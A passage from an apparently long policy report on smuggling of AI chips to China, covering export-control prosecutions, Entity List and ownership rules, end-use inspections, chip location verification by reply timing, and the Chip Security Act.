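Only one of these cases has a named military buyer, and it does not involve AI chips. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls by selling its chip-design tools to NUDT. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research firm, puts the sales at $45.3 million between 2015 and 2021.

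Because NUDT was already on the Entity List, prosecutors had to prove the buyer's identity, the lack of a licence and the sellers' knowledge, but not that NUDT used the tools for weapons. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Cadence admitted that staff at its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred the technology. The bureau described the recipients as developing supercomputers for China's military modernisation and nuclear weapons programmes. Cadence's admission is good evidence that NUDT received the tools, but it does not identify a weapon or simulation that they helped with.

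The case also shows how Commerce and Justice divide the work. The Justice Department took the guilty plea and nearly $118 million in criminal penalties, and BIS imposed a civil penalty of about $95 million. RCR Wireless' *Cadence hit with $140.6 million in fines for tech export violations* reports both penalties, which total about $213 million, well above the figure in its headline. *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, by Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues, calls the $140.6 million a net figure. The BIS penalty plus the $45 million that Cadence forfeited comes to about that amount, so the rest of the criminal penalty presumably overlapped with the civil one. Cadence paid about three times what it had earned from the sales.

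| Case | Amount | Main evidence | Status | Military user named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion sold, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Messages, footage, false documents | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw awaits trial, Chang and Shao are fugitives | No, though prosecutors allege customers with military ties |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million, including attempts | Payments, shipping records | Guilty pleas, October 2025 | No |
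| Yuan and Gong | No total announced | Detained goods, an undercover agent, an informant | Arrested and charged by December 2025 | No |
| Lui | More than $300 million | Alleged false paperwork | Arrested on an indictment, October 2026 | No, only "the Chinese government" |
| Cadence | $45.3 million | The company's admissions | Agreed to plead guilty, July 2025 | Yes, NUDT |

The last column does not rule out that the military got some of the chips. Prosecutors have little reason to spend time on the final buyer, because an unlicensed export is unlawful whoever receives the chips, and the smuggler may not know who the final buyer is.

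### Why cases are hard to bring

Buying the chips is not a crime in China, so Chinese police have no reason to help, and the buyers can keep quiet. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan, so Shao and Chang are out of reach unless they travel. Liaw, Sun, Yuan, Gong and Lui were all in the United States when officers arrested them. American prosecutions therefore mostly catch schemes involving someone in the United States, and a network run entirely from Hong Kong and Malaysia is much less likely to end up in court. This makes indictments a biased sample for estimating how smuggling works.

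Foreign prosecutors can sometimes act where American prosecutors can't. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over an alleged AI server export scheme, according to *Super Micro (NASDAQ: SMCI) Stock Price Slides As Taiwan Prosecutors Indict Nine* (Prior, 2026). But they have to prove a breach of Taiwanese law, and they may be dealing with different servers from those in American cases.

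Intelligence can also be hard to use in court. An intercepted call may reveal where a rack went, but prosecutors have to share the evidence they use with the defence, along with material that might help the defendant. A judge can approve an unclassified summary instead. If that would be unfair to the defendant, the government may have to choose between exposing its source and dropping the charge. BIS can put a company on the Entity List without publishing the intelligence behind the decision, which may be one reason the government has blacklisted Megaspeed but not charged it.

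Manufacturers are hard to prosecute because their products pass through so many hands. Jensen Huang's point about his "customer's customer's customer" would be a weaker defense in court if Nvidia had seen signs of diversion and avoided asking about them. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December 2026 that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, according to Inquisitr. Cadence's case was different because its subsidiary's staff knowingly dealt with the forbidden buyer.

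Delay favours the buyer in every case. The court unsealed the Supermicro charges ten months after the $510 million of servers had shipped, and Liaw's trial will start almost two years after they shipped. On the assumptions used earlier, training DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes about two months on 2,300 B200s, so a buyer with that many smuggled chips could have finished five such runs in the ten months before the unsealing.

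## Preventing diversion before and after a sale

Prosecutors usually act after the chips have gone, so preventing diversion depends on sellers checking their customers, BIS restricting particular buyers and inspectors visiting data centres. Congress may soon also require exported chips to have a way to verify their location.

### Screening the customer

A seller first checks the buyer's name against US blacklists. BIS publishes warning signs, or "red flags", that a seller should investigate before shipping. If the seller ignores them and the goods are diverted, BIS can use this as evidence that the seller knew about the diversion.

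In May 2025 BIS advised sellers of AI chips to ask when the customer was founded, who ultimately owns it, and whether its data centre has enough power and cooling for the order. The power question is especially useful because a seller can calculate how much power the order needs. At about 130 kilowatts a rack, the 244 racks' worth of GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 would need about 32 megawatts, excluding cooling.

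A customer ready to run a large order of chips can name the site where it will install them and show a contract for the electricity. A customer with only an office and a warehouse has nowhere to run them, so it will have to store them or pass them on.

Screening stops some deals. The 600-server order in the name of a Thai company fell through because the chipmaker could not verify the user, and Supermicro's compliance staff put Megaspeed on hold. But prosecutors allege that Supermicro's co-founder then got around the hold. Screening is unlikely to stop an insider who knows what the checkers look for.

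Customer checks also become less effective with each resale, because a company normally checks only its own customer. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang made this point at the Senate hearing in December 2026, where he also acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Nvidia could reduce the problem by requiring each reseller to report the next buyer and the serial numbers, though a reseller could still lie.

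### Why listing by name is easy to evade

An Entity List designation cuts an organisation off from suppliers that obey US law. The Jiangnan Institute's failed tenders suggest that this has some effect. But Northwestern Polytechnical University had been on the list for 25 years when it announced its purchase of two H200s. The Shenzhen supercomputing centre, listed in 2021, later built the world's top-ranked machine with its own custom processors.

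The list's weakness is that it applies to named organisations, so it doesn't cover a new company until BIS adds it. Registering a company can take only days, while BIS has to discover it, assemble evidence and get a committee to vote. BIS listed the server maker Inspur in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. Former executives of Sugon, which BIS listed in 2019, founded another server maker, Nettrix, soon afterwards. Nettrix was already a major supplier of AI servers when BIS listed it, also in March 2025.

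Resellers create a different problem because they need no corporate connection to the final user. Kharon gives the example of Haucore, which supplied a laser diode to an institute of CAEP, the nuclear-weapons laboratory, in a 2021 bid. A manufacturer selling to a firm like this would have to find out who the next customer was. The law requires a licence if the seller knows the goods are for a listed organisation, but the reseller has good reason not to disclose this.

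### The 50% ownership rule

BIS tried to cover subsidiaries with its Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to foreign firms they own at least half of, directly or indirectly. The rule took effect immediately, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the stakes of several listed owners are added together to determine whether a firm meets the ownership threshold.

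| Who owns the unlisted company | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| A listed firm owns 60% | Yes |
| Two listed firms own 30% and 25% | Yes, because together they own 55% |
| A listed firm owns 49% and no other owner is listed | No |
| Former executives of a listed firm own all of it | No, unless they are listed themselves |
| It is an independent reseller | No |

The rule would have covered any majority-owned Inspur subsidiary from its first day, but it would not have covered Nettrix unless listed companies held at least half its shares. A buyer can also get below the threshold by putting a few per cent of the shares in a friend's name.

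The rule was in force for only six weeks, too short to judge its effect. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 under a trade deal with China. Shortly before that year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry made a matching concession, extending the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American organisations by two months. The ownership rule will return in January unless the two governments agree to postpone it again.

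For now, a subsidiary is not restricted merely because its parent is on the list. BIS can still add a subsidiary by name, and according to Kharon, the agency has said it will keep evaluating the risks from these unlisted affiliates.

The suspension of the ownership rule matters less for the most powerful AI chips than for the ordinary processors, network equipment and other parts that a military supercomputer also needs. Sending an H200 to China requires a licence whoever owns the buyer, and so does selling one to a Chinese-owned company abroad.

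### Letters to individual companies

BIS can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement on it, as it did to Nvidia in 2022 for the A100 and H100. In November 2024, after a TSMC chip was found in a Huawei AI processor, the Commerce Department reportedly used the same kind of letter to halt TSMC's shipments of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers.

A letter from BIS can cover a product or a particular buyer, but it binds only the company that receives it, and other suppliers may not know it exists. To cut off Megaspeed in early 2025, BIS would have needed to write to the server makers and distributors as well as Nvidia. Even then, Megaspeed could have bought through a front company, as prosecutors allege it did in Japan.

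### Visiting the site

After a sale, BIS can do an end-use check, sending someone to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. BIS reported about 1,500 of these checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, for all kinds of controlled goods. In the mid-2020s it had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, with a single officer in Singapore covering much of Southeast Asia. Agents from the United States also make visits, as they did at Megaspeed.

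BIS is small relative to the trade it regulates. It has fewer than 600 staff, and Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $194 billion in the year to January 2026.

- Nvidia's sales compared with BIS's budget: $194 billion ÷ $235 million = about 825 times.
- Chips, at Megaspeed's average price: $194 billion ÷ $34,000 = at most 5.7 million.
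- Chips for each end-use check, if BIS checked nothing else: 5.7 million ÷ 1,500 = 3,800.

Most of those chips stay in the United States or go to well-known companies, so BIS doesn't need to look for all of them. But it also has to process licences, and Bloomberg reported in April 2026 on staff shortages and bottlenecks at the bureau, according to CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the bureau's limited resources have made cracking down on smuggling "almost impossible". The convictions in the Hao Global case show that this is too strong.

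One visit can cover thousands of chips if the inspector chooses which ones to check. Suppose an operator has secretly sold 1,000 of its 10,000 chips. If the inspector picks 50 serial numbers at random, the probability that all 50 chips are present is about 0.9 to the power of 50, or 0.5%, so the inspector will almost certainly find that some are missing. If the operator picks the 50, the visit is nearly useless because the operator can choose only chips it still has.

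Checking serial numbers on stickers is not enough either. In the Supermicro case, brokers allegedly moved stickers onto replicas before a Commerce Department inspection. Switching on the servers and reading the numbers electronically is safer, because those are harder to fake with a dummy server.

BIS cannot make surprise end-use checks in China because, under an understanding reached in 2004, China's commerce ministry arranges the visits and sends officials along. For more than two years before late 2022, the ministry did not allow the visits. BIS then announced that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes trade with the company harder. After another 60 days, the company could go on the Entity List. Visits resumed, and in December 2022 BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List.

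The threat worked because these companies wanted to keep buying American goods lawfully. It gives BIS little leverage over a PLA institute that is already blacklisted, and BIS cannot ask to inspect a smuggled server without knowing who has it.

US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal an unexpected route while there is still time to stop the goods, but authorities may lose track of them once a smuggler finds the device or unpacks the server.

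### Checking a chip's location from its reply time

Location verification would let a regulator check chips far more often than inspectors could visit them. The leading method, which measures how quickly a chip answers a message, works like this:

1. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware.
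3. The server verifies the signature, which shows which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, the operator cannot replay an old answer.
4. The server measures how long the exchange took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way:

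- Maximum distance: 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres.

The chip is probably much closer, because cables bend and the equipment takes time to respond. A cautious regulator might use a limit of 1,500 kilometres to allow for radio links, which carry signals about 50% faster than fibre.

For a landmark server in Singapore, the shortest possible times by fibre are roughly these:

| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore (km) | Shortest round trip (milliseconds) |
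|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | 30 | 0.3 |
| Jakarta | 900 | 9 |
| Hainan, China's southern island province | 2,000 | 20 |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 | 26 |
| Shanghai | 3,800 | 38 |

A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, even with the radio allowance. A 40-millisecond reply does not show that the chip is in Shanghai, since a chip in Johor could be on a slow connection. The server would have to try again and use the fastest answer. Ruling out China is harder for chips near its border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a chip there would need to answer a local server within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that it was outside China.

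*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that locating a chip by timing its replies to a landmark server is less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor is in Shanghai, forwarding the server's message there only adds delay. To cheat, someone would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another machine in Johor, or tamper with the landmark server.

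Disconnecting the chip from the internet is easier. The server then gets no reply, and an inspector has to find out why, since the cause could be smuggling, a power cut or a chip still in its crate. For Megaspeed's 50,000 unexplained chips, a list of the serial numbers of chips that had not replied would have been a much better starting point than a gap in customs data.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, reaches a similar conclusion after comparing location methods for accuracy, security, verifiability and repeatability. It favours these timed messages, backed by physical inspections, over video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. The researchers call the cost "feasible but non-trivial". They expect the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but think its shortcomings have received too little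 attention.

How often the server sends its messages matters too. If a smuggler removed 2,300 B200s just after a yearly check, the buyer would have time for several training runs the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro before the next check. Daily messages would reveal within about a day that the chips were missing, but not where they had gone.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it or for what purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU would pass a location check in either case. An official would need the operator's customer records and computing logs to tell the two uses apart. The article also argues that tracking is not feasible at scale, but CSET's more detailed assessment gives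 good reason to doubt that.

### Nvidia's software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool will verify the chips' identity and location for BIS audits.

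AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026) reports that the software was running on more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by then, and also mentions on-site checks after shipment. That is fewer than the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone imported. The requirement targets the right kind of customer, but Nvidia would be checking its own sales. To avoid this conflict of interest, CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the servers.

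### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Earlier versions of the Chip Security Act were more flexible than the chip-tracking mandate people often describe. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), let exporters use on-site audits, certifications by American companies, timed messages or other methods that the commerce secretary approved. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version gives the government up to a year after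 enactment to impose the requirement, and applies it only "to the maximum extent practicable".

Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. This is a serious weakness because DeepSeek's suppliers allegedly waited for inspections abroad to finish before moving the chips to China, and predictable audits would make such moves easier to plan.

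The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's private reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has no written record of this, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require location checks from some customers supports his claim that the basic technology is feasible, though it does not show that the software would withstand a determined smuggler.

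On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released a defence bill that includes chip-tracking requirements. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of the bill's three export-control measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. They also cite Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who said the package would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require a licence rule for remote access. The Act was therefore close to becoming law. It would apply to future exports and transfers, so it would not locate chips that smugglers had already taken to China.

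### The argument over hidden controls

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. The regulator feared "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and never should, because hackers could find and misuse them.

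Supporters of location verification answer that the chip only has to sign a number, which doesn't reveal its owner's data or let the server switch it off. Manufacturers could publish the software for customers to examine, and it would be misleading to call such an open system a backdoor.

The answer does less to address fears about later changes. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that existing methods can also restrict where a chip runs. A future government could require manufacturers to add such a restriction through an update, and a foreign buyer could not easily check whether Nvidia had already added one. Nvidia could therefore lose lawful sales in Malaysia or the Gulf as well as in China. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting the mechanism to reporting locations, though a later Congress could remove the limit.

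Beijing also has a broader objection that would remain even if every customer could inspect the software. In July 2026, it denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### What remains possible once a chip is in China

American officials can try to make a server in Shanghai harder to maintain, but they cannot seize it, and current Nvidia chips have no known remote off switch. Nvidia says it supports only authorised products, and US law already forbids anyone from servicing a chip they know was exported illegally.

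Chinese repair shops limit the effect. In July 2025 Reuters found about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen that repaired banned Nvidia chips, one of which handled up to 500 a month. If 5% of chips need repair each year, a rate assumed here only for illustration, that one shop could look after a large stock:

- Repairs a year: 500 × 12 = 6,000.
- Chips it could support: 6,000 ÷ 0.05 = 120,000.

At the same failure rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would still have about 857 working after three years without repairs. Withholding spare parts would gradually reduce a Chinese user's computing power, but the user would have finished most projects long before running out of working chips.

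Withholding software would do even less in the short run. Copies of Nvidia's drivers and programming tools are widely available, and a military laboratory can keep using an old version on machines that never connect to the internet. The laboratory would miss improvements for newer AI models and fixes for security flaws. Nvidia could require each chip to get new authorisation before running new software, but China objects to such controls and Nvidia has promised not to build them.

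Cutting off further supply has a larger effect because newer chips are much faster. One B200 equals about seven A100s in total processing performance, so a laboratory that can keep its A100s running but cannot replace them will fall behind one that can buy Blackwell chips. How far it falls behind depends increasingly on Chinese manufacturers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that even allowing H200 sales did not seem to slow China's push to replace American AI chips with its own.
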